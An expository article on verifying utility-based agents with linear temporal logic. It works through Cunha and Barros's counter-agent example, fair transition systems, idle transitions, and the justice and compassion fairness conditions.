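# Verifying utility-based agents with temporal logic: transition systems, justice conditions and fair executions

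## What it means to verify an agent that maximises utility

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state, and it chooses actions to reach states with high numbers. Here, a state assigns a value to every variable of the system, including the one that records the current place in the program. Verification is the branch of computer science that looks for mathematical proof that a program behaves as its designers intend on every possible run, not only on the runs somebody has tried.

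The usual verification methods derive what a program can do from its text. That is not quite enough for a utility-based agent, because what it does also depends on what it would have gained by doing something else. To address this, Cunha and Barros (2003), in *Towards Utility-based Programming*, proposed taking an existing model of programs with a developed theory of proof and adding a utility function and a rule for comparing runs.

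### Goals, utilities and runs without end

A simpler kind of agent has a goal, a set of states that it must reach. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook that Cunha and Barros cite, explain the difference with an automated taxi whose goal is the passenger's destination. Many routes achieve the goal, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others, and the goal alone gives the taxi no basis for choosing between them. A utility function provides one because it ranks states, rather than only separating those that are good enough from those that are not.

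Russell and Norvig name two situations in which the ranking matters most. In the first, goals conflict, as speed and safety do, and the utility function fixes the trade-off. In the second, there are several goals, none certain to be achieved, and utility lets the agent weigh the importance of each against its chance of success. For the second case, the agent in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from a later edition of the textbook, maximises expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cunha and Barros leave probability out of their first version, in which each action has exactly one result. Goals allow faster decisions, since an agent can take any action that satisfies its goal without comparing it with the others. A designer can sometimes translate a utility function into a set of goals that lead to the same decisions.

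A utility function on states does not determine what an agent should do, because it does not specify when the utility counts. Consider an agent that never halts and must choose between two branches. The utilities of the states to come are 1, 1, 1 and so on for ever on the first branch, and 0, 0, then 5 for ever on the second. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first branch, while one that cares where the utility finally settles takes the second. A third branch, with utilities alternating 0, 3, 0, 3 for ever, has no final utility. Adding up the utilities does not rank the branches either, because all three sums are infinite.

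An agent that runs without end needs a decision criterion, a rule that uses the utility function to select the preferred executions from a set. Cunha and Barros see no consensus on which rule is right and leave the choice to the designer. Their language offers three criteria, based on the final utility, a lookahead of a fixed number of steps, or all future changes in utility, with later changes counting for less.

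### A logic for systems that do not halt

Early work on program correctness dealt with programs that read an input, compute and stop. Operating systems and most agents do not work this way. *Temporal Verification of Reactive Systems* (Manna and Pnueli, 1995) covers reactive systems, which keep interacting with their environment instead of computing a final value. Its examples include air traffic control and programs that control trains. The behaviour of such a system is naturally described as an execution, an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and moves only by steps the system allows. A program that stops fits the same description if its last state repeats for ever.

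Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about such sequences. It takes statements about a single state ("the doors are closed") and adds operators that refer to later positions in the sequence. *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1981) defines four of these operators. The examples in the table are about a lift.

| Operator | Holds at a position when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
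| □p, "always p" | p holds there and at every later position | □(if the lift is moving, its doors are closed) |
| ◇p, "eventually p" | p holds there or at some later position | ◇(the lift is at the ground floor) |
| ○p, "next p" | p holds at the position immediately after | ○(the doors are open) |
| p U q, "p until q" | q holds there or later, and p holds at every position before that | (the doors are closed) U (the lift has stopped) |

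The present counts as part of the future, so a lift already at the ground floor satisfies the second formula. "Until" is stronger than the English word sometimes is, because p U q is true only if q eventually happens.

Most useful statements combine operators, and their order matters. □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, because from every position there is a later one where it holds. ◇□p means that p holds permanently from some position on. A lift that keeps returning to the ground floor satisfies □◇(ground floor), but it satisfies ◇□(ground floor) only if it eventually stays there permanently. ◇□p therefore implies □◇p, but not the other way round. A promise of service has the form □(p → ◇q), for example that whenever somebody calls the lift, it eventually comes.

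In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Leslie Lamport divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Few of the algorithms that interested Lamport were supposed to stop, so he had to generalise these two notions to safety and liveness.

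Exact definitions followed in the 1980s. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states. Write σ for an infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

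A safety property is violated at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. Testing an agent for a finite time can therefore show that it violates a safety property, but never that it violates a liveness property. For example, an agent that has wandered for a million steps without reaching its target may still reach it eventually.

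Many properties belong to neither type, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the until formula p U q combines the safety property that p does not fail before q happens with the liveness property that q eventually happens. The division is useful because the two parts require different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that falls as the system makes progress and cannot fall for ever.

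### Satisfying a formula

A system satisfies a formula when every execution that the model admits satisfies it. Manna gives this definition in *Software Development Technologies for Reactive, Real-Time, and Hybrid Systems*, a summary of his Stanford group's research from 1993 to 1998. If even one execution violates the formula, however unlikely that execution is, the system does not satisfy it. A system can therefore fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. For example, if some executions reach the target and others never do, the system satisfies neither "eventually at the target" nor "never at the target".

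For a utility-based agent everything then turns on which executions the model admits. There are three candidates, each contained in the one before:

- all executions of the underlying program, which is the agent's program with the utility function and decision criterion removed;
- the just executions, those that meet a fairness condition called justice, which rules out ignoring for ever a step that stays available;
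- the preferred executions, which the decision criterion selects from the just ones.

"The agent always reaches its target" is a different claim for each set, and it may be false for the first two and true for the third. Any property that holds for every execution in a set also holds for every execution in a subset of it. A designer who has proved that the underlying program never leaves a permitted range therefore doesn't need to prove it again after adding a utility function. Properties that depend on the agent's choices still have to be proved with the utility function included.

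The two broad ways to establish that a system satisfies a formula are deductive proof and model checking. In a deductive proof, rules reduce the temporal formula to statements in ordinary logic, most of them about single steps, which a person or a theorem prover then proves. Model checking uses a search instead. One common version, as Manna describes it, builds an automaton (a simple abstract machine) for the negation of the formula and explores it together with the states of the system, looking for an execution that violates the formula. If the search covers everything and finds none, the formula holds. Model checking needs little human help and produces a counterexample when the property fails, but in general it works only for systems with finitely many states. Deductive proof also covers systems with infinitely many states, but it needs some interaction with the user.

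Neither method takes a utility function directly. A temporal formula is true or false of a single execution, but whether an execution is preferred depends on the alternatives, which may lie outside it. Using either method therefore requires expressing the agent's preferences in a form it can handle. Cunha and Barros translate the agent into an ordinary program that is meant to have exactly the preferred executions.

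### The language and the counter agent

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977 with *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. He argued that the classical approach had ignored programs for which halting is abnormal, and he proposed as a correctness condition for an operating system that every request eventually leads to a grant. He and Zohar Manna developed the approach over many years. Manna and Pnueli (1992) covered models and specifications in *The Temporal Logic of Reactive and Concurrent Systems*, and their 1995 volume covered proofs of safety. Their examples use a small notation, the Simple Programming Language (SPL). Manna's group built the Stanford Temporal Prover, a tool that accepts SPL programs and combines deduction with model checking. In 2003, Alcino Cunha and José Barros of the University of Minho in Portugal took a subset of SPL and gave each process a utility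 function and a decision criterion, calling the result the Utility-based Simple Programming Language. Other agent programming languages mostly tried to match elaborate logics of belief and desire, but Cunha and Barros wanted to add as little as possible to a language that already had a proof method. Their report covers only the first phase of the project, a single agent acting alone.

Cunha and Barros illustrate the language with a program that they themselves call "very simple (and useless)". It is the counter agent. In a plainer notation than theirs, the whole program is this:

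```
variable: x, an integer from −10 to 10
utility: −|x|
decision criterion: look one step ahead

as long as x ≠ 0, repeat:
    raise x by 1    (guard: x ≠ 10)
  or
    lower x by 1    (guard: x ≠ −10)
```

The first line declares an integer x between −10 and 10 without setting a starting value, so x may start anywhere in that range. The next two lines make this a utility-based agent. They define the utility as minus the absolute value of x and the decision criterion as looking one step ahead. The rest corresponds to ordinary SPL. While x is not 0, the program either raises or lowers x by 1. Each branch has a guard, a condition that must be true before the branch may run, and the two guards keep x within its range. In SPL, either branch of an "or" may run if its guard is true, whereas in the utility-based language the agent chooses between them according to its preferences.

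When x = 3, the utility is −3. Raising x would give −4 and lowering it would give −2, so the agent lowers x. When x = −3, it raises x instead. The two options could tie only at x = 0, where the loop has already ended. On this informal reading, an agent that starts at x = 10 reaches 0 in ten moves.

In temporal logic the claim is ◇(x = 0), a liveness property. A model checker could settle it quickly, since the model has only 63 states (21 values of x for each of three places in the program). A deductive proof is still useful because it shows which assumptions the result depends on, and because an argument that x gets closer to 0 with each move holds whether the range ends at 10 or at ten million.

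The formula and the utility function are separate statements of what the designer wants, and an agent can maximise its utility without satisfying the formula. If the utility is changed from −|x| to |x| and nothing else changes, an agent that starts at any value other than 0 moves away from 0 until it reaches the end of the range. The guard then forces it back one step, it returns to the end, and the cycle repeats. The agent meets the criterion for maximising utility but never reaches 0.

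Even with the original utility, a proof that x always reaches 0 has to exclude two kinds of execution. In one, x stays at 5 for ever, because the model always allows a step in which nothing changes. In the other, x alternates between 3 and 4 for ever. The program then uses both of its branches infinitely often, and nothing in the loop's code forbids this. The model offers several means of excluding these executions: the guards and the loop condition, the justice condition, the utility function and the decision criterion. Does x reach 0 in every preferred execution, and which of these means does the proof need?

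## Initial states, steps and the idle transition

A proof that x reaches 0 needs a precise account of which sequences of states count as executions of the counter agent. For ordinary programs, Manna and Pnueli give that account with a fair transition system, written ⟨V, Θ, T, J, C⟩:

- V is a finite set of typed variables. It includes the program's data and, for each process, a control variable that records the current place in its text.
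- Θ, the initial condition, is a formula that is true of exactly the initial states.
- T is a set of transitions, always including the idle transition, which leaves the state unchanged.
- J is the set of transitions in T that must meet the justice condition.
- C is the set of transitions in T that must meet compassion, a stronger fairness condition.

A transition τ is a function that maps each state s to τ(s), the set of states that may follow s. τ is enabled at s if τ(s) has at least one member, and otherwise cannot occur there. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi use a coarser model with one such function for each process. In a fair transition system each process usually has several, roughly one for each basic statement in its text.

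The Stanford Temporal Prover works on this model. Manna, Anuchitanukul and colleagues (1994), in *STeP*, point out that the tool can verify any system that somebody can express as a fair transition system, whether or not it began as an SPL program. But the model has no place for a utility function. Cunha and Barros therefore define a utility-based fair transition system, ⟨V, Θ, T, u, ρ⟩. V, Θ and T are as before, with a single control variable π because there is only one process. The utility function is u, with real numbers as its values, and the decision criterion is ρ. Given u and a set of executions Ω, ρ has to meet two conditions:

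- ρ(u, Ω) ⊆ Ω, so it selects only from the executions it receives.
- If Ω is not empty, ρ(u, Ω) is not empty either.

Without the second condition, an agent might have no preferred executions. It would then satisfy every temporal formula, because there would be no execution that violates one.

Cunha and Barros omit J and C. They require justice of every transition except the idle one, so they need no list of just transitions, and they hold that compassion does not apply to the few kinds of statement in their language. They call all non-idle transitions diligent.

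An infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … is an execution if it meets two requirements:

- Initiality: s₀ satisfies Θ.
- Consecution: for every j ≥ 0 there is a transition τ in T such that sⱼ₊₁ is in τ(sⱼ).

Neither requirement involves u or ρ, so the utility function does not affect which steps are possible. Names for these sequences vary. In the lecture course *Verification* by Finkbeiner, Schewe and colleagues (2007), a sequence that meets both requirements is a run, and a computation is a run that is also fair. Cunha and Barros use "computation" more narrowly still, to mean a preferred execution.

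### From program text to transitions

Manna and Pnueli describe a transition by a formula, called its transition relation, because listing τ(s) for every state would be tedious, or impossible if there were infinitely many states. In this formula, an unprimed variable stands for the value before the step and a primed one for the value after it. For example, x = 1 ∧ x′ = 0 describes a step that takes x from 1 to 0. A transition is enabled at a state if some choice of values for the primed variables makes its relation true.

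If a transition relation omits a variable's primed copy, that variable may take any value of its type after the step, whereas in most programming languages a variable keeps its value until an assignment changes it. Each relation therefore has to list the variables that stay the same. Cunha and Barros abbreviate this list as pres(U), which means u′ = u for every variable u in U.

The translation puts a label before and after every statement in the program and maps each label to a number, called its location. The control variable π holds the current location. In the table, a is the location before the statement, b is the location after it, and m is the location where the body of a loop begins.

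| Statement | Transition relation |
| --- | --- |
| guard c do v := e | c ∧ π = a ∧ π′ = b ∧ v′ = e ∧ pres(V − {π, v}) |
| await c | c ∧ π = a ∧ π′ = b ∧ pres(V − {π}) |
| while c do S (another round) | c ∧ π = a ∧ π′ = m ∧ pres(V − {π}) |
| while c do S (leaving the loop) | ¬c ∧ π = a ∧ π′ = b ∧ pres(V − {π}) |

A guarded assignment changes one data variable and moves the agent to the next location, while an await statement only moves the agent. Neither is enabled when its condition c is false, so the agent must stay where it is. A loop with a false condition lets the agent continue to the statement after the loop.

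The language has two more ways of combining statements, concatenation ("first this, then that") and choice ("this or that"). They produce no transitions because they only make locations coincide. In a concatenation, the location after the first statement is the location before the second. In a choice, the two branches share a start location and an end location. Similarly, the end of a loop's body is the same location as the start of the loop, so the program returns to the test.

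Choosing a branch and carrying out its first statement are therefore a single step, and a decision is a state in which more than one diligent transition is enabled. If the agent chose in a separate step, before testing the guard, it could commit to a branch whose guard is false and get stuck there.

In Manna and Pnueli's example program ANY-Y, the loop test is one transition with two possible outcomes, whereas Cunha and Barros use two transitions. For a single agent this makes no difference to the executions, because exactly one of the two is enabled at the test and nothing else can change the variables in the meantime. It could matter for justice if another process kept switching the condition between true and false, because the single transition would stay enabled throughout, but neither of the two separate transitions would.

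### The counter agent as a transition system

The counter agent has three locations: 0 at the loop test, 1 inside the loop, where it chooses between raising and lowering x, and 2 after the loop. Its variables are x and π. Since x may start anywhere in its range, the initial condition is just π = 0, and there are 21 initial states. The transitions are:

| Transition | Relation |
| --- | --- |
| τ₁, enter the loop | π = 0 ∧ x ≠ 0 ∧ π′ = 1 ∧ x′ = x |
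| τ₂, leave the loop | π = 0 ∧ x = 0 ∧ π′ = 2 ∧ x′ = x |
| τ₃, raise x | π = 1 ∧ x ≠ 10 ∧ π′ = 0 ∧ x′ = x + 1 |
| τ₄, lower x | π = 1 ∧ x ≠ −10 ∧ π′ = 0 ∧ x′ = x − 1 |
| τI, idle | π′ = π ∧ x′ = x |

The first four transitions are diligent. Each changes π, as does the transition for every statement in the language, so a diligent step can always be distinguished from an idle one.

The agent can reach 42 of the 63 states. At location 0 it can have any of the 21 values of x. It reaches location 1 only with x ≠ 0, which gives 20 more states, and location 2 only with x = 0, which gives one. The agent has a choice in 18 of these states, those at location 1 with x between −9 and 9. At 10 it can only lower x, and at −10 it can only raise it. The type of x would impose these limits even without the guards, because no state has x = 11 and an unguarded "raise x" would have no successor at 10.

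Here is one execution that starts from x = 2:

| Position | π | x | Transition to the next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | τ₁, enter the loop |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | τ₄, lower x |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | τ₁, enter the loop |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | τ₄, lower x |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | τ₂, leave the loop |
| 5 and all later positions | 2 | 0 | τI, idle |

Initiality holds because π is 0 at position 0, and consecution holds because a transition leads from each row to the next. Changing x by 1 takes two steps, the test and the assignment. Going from x = 10 to x = 0 therefore takes twenty steps, and a twenty-first leaves the loop.

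The same two requirements allow many other executions from x = 2. The agent could take τ₃ at position 1 and go up to 3, or alternate between 2 and 3 forever. It could also idle any number of times between the steps in the table. It cannot go directly from (π = 0, x = 2) to (π = 0, x = 1), since no transition changes x while leaving π at 0.

Cunha and Barros print a version of this model in which τ₁ and τ₂ lack the conjunct x′ = x. This looks like a slip in the figure rather than a fault in the method, because their general rule for loops includes the missing part. Taken literally, the printed τ₁ would let the agent enter the loop from x = 7 with any of the 21 values, for example 8. The agent could then lower x to 7, return to the test, enter the loop with 8 again, and continue like this for ever, lowering x at every opportunity but never reaching 0. Under the printed τ₂, an agent that had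 reached 0 could leave the loop with x = 7 and finish there. All 63 states would be reachable. The printed version also conflicts with a later step, where Cunha and Barros turn the agent into an ordinary program and assume that each transition has at most one successor in any state.

### Why the agent can always idle

Once the counter agent has left the loop, none of its diligent transitions is enabled, but its execution must be infinite. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) fills the remaining positions with copies of the last state or with dummy events. The idle transition builds this into the model. Finkbeiner and colleagues also introduce it to handle the case where no other transition is enabled.

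In the counter agent, any sequence that reaches x = 0 leaves the loop at the next step. Without the idle transition, it would then have no successor, and it would not count as an execution because executions must be infinite. The only executions left would be those in which x never reaches 0, so the model would satisfy □(x ≠ 0), the opposite of what the designer wants to prove.

The idle transition is enabled in every state, although for this purpose it would be enough to enable it only where no diligent transition is enabled. Enabling it everywhere lets a model of one process account for the steps of others. ANY-Y, for example, has one process that keeps adding 1 to y as long as it finds x = 0, and another that sets x to 1. Its executions are all the interleavings of their steps, so only one process moves at a time. Suppose we model the first process alone, using only y and the process's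 control variable. When the second process moves, neither variable changes, so the step is an idle one in the smaller model. If that model allowed idling only after termination, it could not represent interleavings in which the second process moves before the first has terminated.

A property proved with idle steps allowed everywhere doesn't depend on the process running alone. This will mostly benefit Cunha and Barros later, since they chose SPL with the intention of adding more processes. They list the need for idle transitions and the fairness conditions among the main difficulties in designing the language. An idle step lengthens an execution without changing its utility, so the decision criterion has to ignore idle steps when comparing executions.

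### Termination, deadlock, stuttering and silent steps

The idle transition makes some standard definitions unusable. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* defines a terminal state as one without outgoing transitions, but a system that can always idle has no such states. *PLTL Partitioned Model Checking for Reactive Systems under Fairness Assumptions* requires every state to have a successor and notes that its systems therefore cannot deadlock. An idle transition gives every state a successor, even if the agent cannot continue its work.

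For an agent that can always idle, termination and deadlock have to be defined in terms of the diligent transitions. The agent has terminated when π is at the final location. It is deadlocked when π is at some other location and no diligent transition is enabled. The counter agent can deadlock if the branch that lowers x is removed. If x starts at 3, this reduced agent raises it to 10, enters the loop once more and stops at location 1, where the guard on raising x is false. It then idles for ever, as a terminated agent does, and only the value of π distinguishes the two cases.

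The full counter agent never deadlocks. At location 0, either x ≠ 0 or x = 0, so one of τ₁ and τ₂ is enabled. At location 1, x cannot be both 10 and −10, so at least one of τ₃ and τ₄ is enabled.

"Stuttering" is another name for idling, and Finkbeiner and colleagues use both words for the same transition. In Leslie Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), however, stuttering is relative to a chosen list of variables. A TLA specification usually contains a formula □[Next]_vars, which requires every step either to be one of the program's own steps or to leave the variables in the list vars unchanged. Other variables may change during a stuttering step, so it may be a real step of another component, whereas Manna and Pnueli's idle transition leaves every variable of the system unchanged. TLA also restricts its formulas so that inserting or removing stuttering steps never affects their truth.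 In linear temporal logic, such steps can affect a formula's truth, because the "next" operator refers to the position immediately after the present one. For instance, the formula □(π = 1 → ○(π = 0)) is false for the counter agent only because the agent can idle at location 1.

Some agent languages also use "idling" for a silent step, one whose name an observer cannot see, which is different from an idle step. *PLTL Partitioned Model Checking* gives an example in which a detailed model is compared with a simpler one. Any action that has no counterpart in the simpler model is renamed τ, the usual symbol for a silent action (unrelated to the τ that stands for an arbitrary transition here), but it may still alter the state. An agent that revises its beliefs without acting on its surroundings could take a silent step, but the step would be diligent in a transition system whose states include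 those beliefs. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) mentions an assumption from models of timed systems that an agent that can perform silent actions should never wait unnecessarily. If silent actions were idle steps, an agent could satisfy this assumption by doing nothing.

### Idling for ever

The idle transition is enabled in every state, so initiality and consecution allow the execution in which x stays at 5 forever, with π = 0 throughout. The model therefore does not satisfy ◇(x = 0) under these two requirements alone. Idling forever violates the property from 20 of the 21 initial states. The exception is x = 0, where the property already holds at the start.

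The difficulty affects every system with an idle transition, and it is not confined to the initial states. After any finite number of steps the agent may begin to idle and never stop. Suppose that p and q are statements about single states, and call a state reachable if some execution contains it. If initiality and consecution are the only requirements, the usual liveness formulas then hold under these conditions:

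| Formula | Holds of every execution exactly when |
| --- | --- |
| ◇p | p is true in every initial state |
| □◇p | p is true in every reachable state |
| ◇□p | p is true in every reachable state |
| □(p → ◇q) | q is true in every reachable state where p is true |

The last row is the service guarantee, "whenever somebody calls, the lift eventually comes". A lift would satisfy this guarantee only if it were already there at every call. None of the four formulas can express progress by the agent, since each reduces to a condition on states that would hold without any progress. Safety properties of the form □p are unaffected, because idling adds no new states.

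Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe the same problem in a model where executions may be finite. In their example, the program "x := 1; y := 3" may stop at any point, so it can carry out both assignments, only the first, or neither. The liveness property that y eventually equals 3 fails in the last two cases. They conclude that no interesting liveness property holds without an assumption of progress, which requires a system to eventually take a further step whenever one is available. They add that almost all real implementations satisfy this assumption and that many authors rely on it without mentioning it.

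In their account, linear temporal logic has a built-in progress assumption because it considers only infinite sequences and excludes states without successors. This assumption is trivially satisfied in a system with an idle transition. The sequence that remains at x = 5 is infinite, and each of its states is its own successor. The counter agent needs a form of progress that counts only diligent steps.

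In October 2025 a user of TLA+, the specification language based on TLA, asked its mailing list why a temporal property failed for a simple model of a job that passes from "created" to "inProgress" to "completed". Stephan (2025), in *Temporal property unexpectedly fails*, replied that such a specification allows endless stuttering after finitely many steps, and that the shortest counterexample would be to stutter forever in the initial state. He recommended adding weak fairness, another name for justice, and expected the property to hold then.

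The general diagnosis is correct, but that particular formula would not have held even with weak fairness. In TLA's notation, the formula required infinitely many steps that start with the job completed and change some variable, and the model has no such steps. The counterexample that the user posted had reached "completed" before the stuttering began, and a fairness condition is not supposed to exclude an execution in which the job finishes.

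A condition on endless idling should exclude it only when a diligent transition remains enabled, as justice does. Justice admits the execution in which the counter agent stays at location 2 with x = 0, since no diligent transition is enabled there. It excludes the execution in which the agent stays at location 0 with x = 5, since τ₁ is enabled at every position.

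## Justice: which executions count as fair

Computer scientists first needed a condition like justice for programs with several processes. *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, 1981) begins with two processes that share a variable b, initially true. One process sets b to false. The other loops, doing nothing, while b is true. This program should terminate, but in one of its executions only the looping process ever runs. The usual termination proofs require a quantity that falls with every step, and no such quantity exists here because no step of that execution changes the state. A proof has to assume that the other process eventually gets a turn, and that assumption is hard to state without making it too strong or too weak.

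### Impartiality, justice and compassion

Lehmann and colleagues give each process a single transition function and label each step of an execution with the process that made it. Their simplest condition, impartiality, requires every process to move infinitely often in an infinite execution. This excludes the endless loop above, but it also requires moves even from a process that has finished. Suppose one process performs a single skip (a statement that does nothing) and stops, while another starts with y = 1 and adds 1 to y as long as y is positive. The skip can occur only once, so no infinite execution is impartial. Anyone who considered only impartial executions would conclude that this program always terminates, although y can grow forever.

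Justice avoids the mistake because it depends on whether a transition is enabled. An infinite execution is just if every transition that is continuously enabled from some point on occurs infinitely often. If y grows forever and the skip never occurs, the execution is unjust, because the skip stays enabled throughout. If the skip occurs once and y grows forever afterwards, the execution is just, because the skip is no longer enabled. The definition therefore correctly allows the program an infinite just execution.

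Justice is too weak for processes that compete for a resource. Lehmann and colleagues show this with two processes that repeatedly enter a critical section, a part of the program that only one of them may execute at a time. They coordinate through a semaphore, here a variable y that starts at 1. A process can enter only when y > 0. It sets y to 0 when it enters and back to 1 when it leaves. Suppose one process waits to enter while the other enters and leaves over and over. The waiting process can enter only while the other is outside, so its transition is never continuously enabled, and the process may wait forever in a just execution.

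Compassion, which Lehmann and colleagues call fairness, excludes that execution because it requires every transition enabled infinitely often to occur infinitely often. Tripakis (2019) shows the difference between justice and compassion with a smaller example in *Formal System Modeling*. One process keeps adding 1 to x, and a second can move only when x > 4. Justice guarantees that the second process moves. If the second process can move only when x is also even, it is enabled only at every other step, so guaranteeing a move requires compassion.

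In temporal logic, write enabled(τ) for "τ is enabled at this position" and occurs(τ) for "the step from this position is a τ step". An infinite execution meets each condition if the formula holds for every transition τ that the condition covers:

| Condition | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Impartiality | □◇occurs(τ) |
| Justice | ◇□enabled(τ) → □◇occurs(τ) |
| Compassion | □◇enabled(τ) → □◇occurs(τ) |

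*Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra* (2015) translates the 1981 definition of justice as ◇□enabled(τ) → □◇occurs(τ). An equivalent formula, often easier to check, is □◇(¬enabled(τ) ∨ occurs(τ)), which means that again and again τ is either disabled or occurs. Compassion is the stronger condition □◇enabled(τ) → □◇occurs(τ). Since ◇□enabled(τ) implies □◇enabled(τ), every compassionate execution is just. Every impartial execution is compassionate, because impartiality requires □◇occurs(τ) whether or not τ is enabled again and again. A program that terminates on all just executions therefore terminates on all compassionate ones, but the converse does not always hold.

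Cunha and Barros word justice slightly differently, requiring that no diligent transition be continuously enabled beyond some position without ever occurring after that position. This is equivalent to requiring that such a transition occur infinitely often. If τ stayed enabled but occurred only finitely often, there would be a position after which it never occurred, which their wording forbids.

A designer can put such a condition in the model or in the formula. Tripakis points out that instead of proving φ for the fair executions, one can prove "if the execution is fair, then φ" for all executions. Cunha and Barros put justice in the model, so the decision criterion receives only just executions. *Towards Proving Liveness on Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2026) takes the same approach. The user names a set of just transitions, which may include internal steps of the computer's memory,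 and proves liveness for the runs that are fair to that set.

### What justice requires of a single agent

The counter agent has four diligent transitions and therefore four justice conditions. In Cunha and Barros's language, a single agent's justice conditions always reduce to one, because each diligent transition is enabled at only one program location and the agent leaves that location when the transition occurs.

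The claim is that an execution is unjust exactly when, from some position on, the agent idles for ever in a state where a diligent transition is enabled. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose that an execution is unjust. Then some diligent transition τ is enabled at every position from k on and never occurs there. τ is enabled only at one location, a, so π = a at every position from k on. Any diligent step would change π, so every step from k on is idle. The agent idles for ever in a state where τ is enabled.
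- Suppose that from position k on the agent idles for ever in a state where a diligent transition τ is enabled. The state never changes again, so τ stays enabled. τ does not occur, because its occurrence would change π. The execution is therefore unjust.

Let canAct mean "some diligent transition is enabled" and acts mean "the next step is diligent". Together, the justice conditions amount to □(canAct → ◇acts), which means that whenever the agent can act, it eventually does. This is the progress assumption that van Glabbeek and Höfner describe, except that idle steps don't count as progress.

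Justice doesn't determine which action the agent takes or guarantee every option a turn. Van Glabbeek and Höfner illustrate this with a clerk who serves customers at three windows. Serving a customer takes more than one step, and the clerk can't begin with another in the meantime. Suppose she only ever serves window 1. Customers wait at window 2 all day, but the transition "begin serving window 2" is disabled each time she is busy at window 1. Her behaviour is just because that transition is never continuously enabled.

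Compassion would make the clerk serve window 2, but it would also require more than her manager may want. If a customer at window 3 keeps leaving and coming back, and is there infinitely often when the clerk is free, she must eventually serve him, however brief his visits. Serving the windows in order does not guarantee this, because he may always arrive just after she starts serving window 1 and leave just before she finishes serving window 2. He is waiting when she is free between the two, but it is window 2's turn. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite Fischer and Paterson's result that a scheduler for n windows needs at least n! storage states to be strongly fair, but only n to be weakly fair. For cases like the clerk's, they propose an intermediate condition, strong weak fairness, under which she must serve a customer who keeps waiting and whom she is infinitely often free to serve.

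Compassion can conflict with maximizing utility, which is a worse drawback for a utility-based agent than the effort compassion requires. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 5. Both are enabled infinitely often, so compassion would require the agent to choose the action that earns 1 infinitely often, even though the other action always earns more. This conflict is a good reason to leave compassion out, though Cunha and Barros say only that it does not apply to the statements in their language, which has no semaphores. Agents whose behaviour comes from plans can still need compassion, as a later section explains.

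### A just execution that never reaches 0

The counter agent can move x from 1 to 2 and back for ever. The execution repeats these four states:

| State | Enabled diligent transitions | Transition to the next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π = 0, x = 1 | τ₁ | τ₁, enter the loop |
| π = 1, x = 1 | τ₃, τ₄ | τ₃, raise x |
| π = 0, x = 2 | τ₁ | τ₁, enter the loop |
| π = 1, x = 2 | τ₃, τ₄ | τ₄, lower x |

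No transition is enabled in all four states, so the execution is just. It never idles, which by the argument above is all that justice requires, but x never reaches 0. A similar execution exists from every starting value except 0 (from 10, x can alternate between 10 and 9). Adding justice to the model therefore leaves ◇(x = 0) false from the same 20 initial states as before.

Justice establishes some liveness properties of the counter agent. An agent inside the loop always returns to the loop test, so □(π = 1 → ◇(π = 0)) holds for every just execution. An agent that finds x = 0 at the test eventually leaves the loop. Both properties failed when the agent could idle forever. Justice would also be enough for ◇(x = 0) if every change to x moved it towards 0, but the model does not yet ensure that.

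Compassion would not rule out the walk between 1 and 2 either, because τ₁, τ₃ and τ₄ all occur infinitely often in it and τ₂ is never enabled. The designer wants the step "lower x when x = 1", but τ₄ covers lowering x from any value, so taking it infinitely often at x = 2 is enough to satisfy compassion.

One could apply strong fairness to each individual step, so that lowering x from 1 to 0 has its own fairness requirement. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that no fairness condition on a finite-state system is stronger than this. Under it, such a system satisfies "eventually reach a state in G" exactly when it can still get to G from every reachable state. The counter agent can get to x = 0 from all of its 42 reachable states, so x would reach 0 in every execution that is fair in this sense. The same would be true with the utility function |x|, which is meant to keep the agent away from 0,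 so the result would not depend on the utility function. Justice is a weaker condition that lets the agent's preferences determine its choices.

### Diligent steps that change nothing

The proof that justice only excludes endless idling assumed that every diligent transition changes the state. Without that assumption, an idle step could also count as a diligent one, because an execution does not record which transition caused each step. Cunha and Barros count a transition as occurring wherever the next state is one that the transition can produce from the current state. If a diligent transition can lead from s to s, as the idle one does, a step from s to s counts as an occurrence of both.

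Suppose, for example, that a designer models a counter without a control variable, so that x is the whole state. Its only diligent transition is an attempt to lower x that may fail:

x > 0 ∧ (x′ = x − 1 ∨ x′ = x)

In the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, every step counts as a failed attempt, so the execution is just even if the agent never tried. The condition "whenever the agent can act, it eventually does" no longer rules out inaction, because standing still counts as acting.

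Labels on the steps, like those of Lehmann and colleagues, distinguish endless failed attempts, which are just, from endless idling, which is unjust. However, both executions have the same sequence of states, and the failed attempts remain in the model. Any formula about states that fails for the idle execution also fails for them, so the labels don't help prove ◇(x = 0).

Sometimes a designer wants justice to allow executions in which the state never changes. In the semaphore program, a process outside its critical section can either stay there or ask to enter, and staying counts as one of its own steps. If both processes stay outside forever, the execution is therefore just. This is reasonable because neither process is obliged to use the resource.

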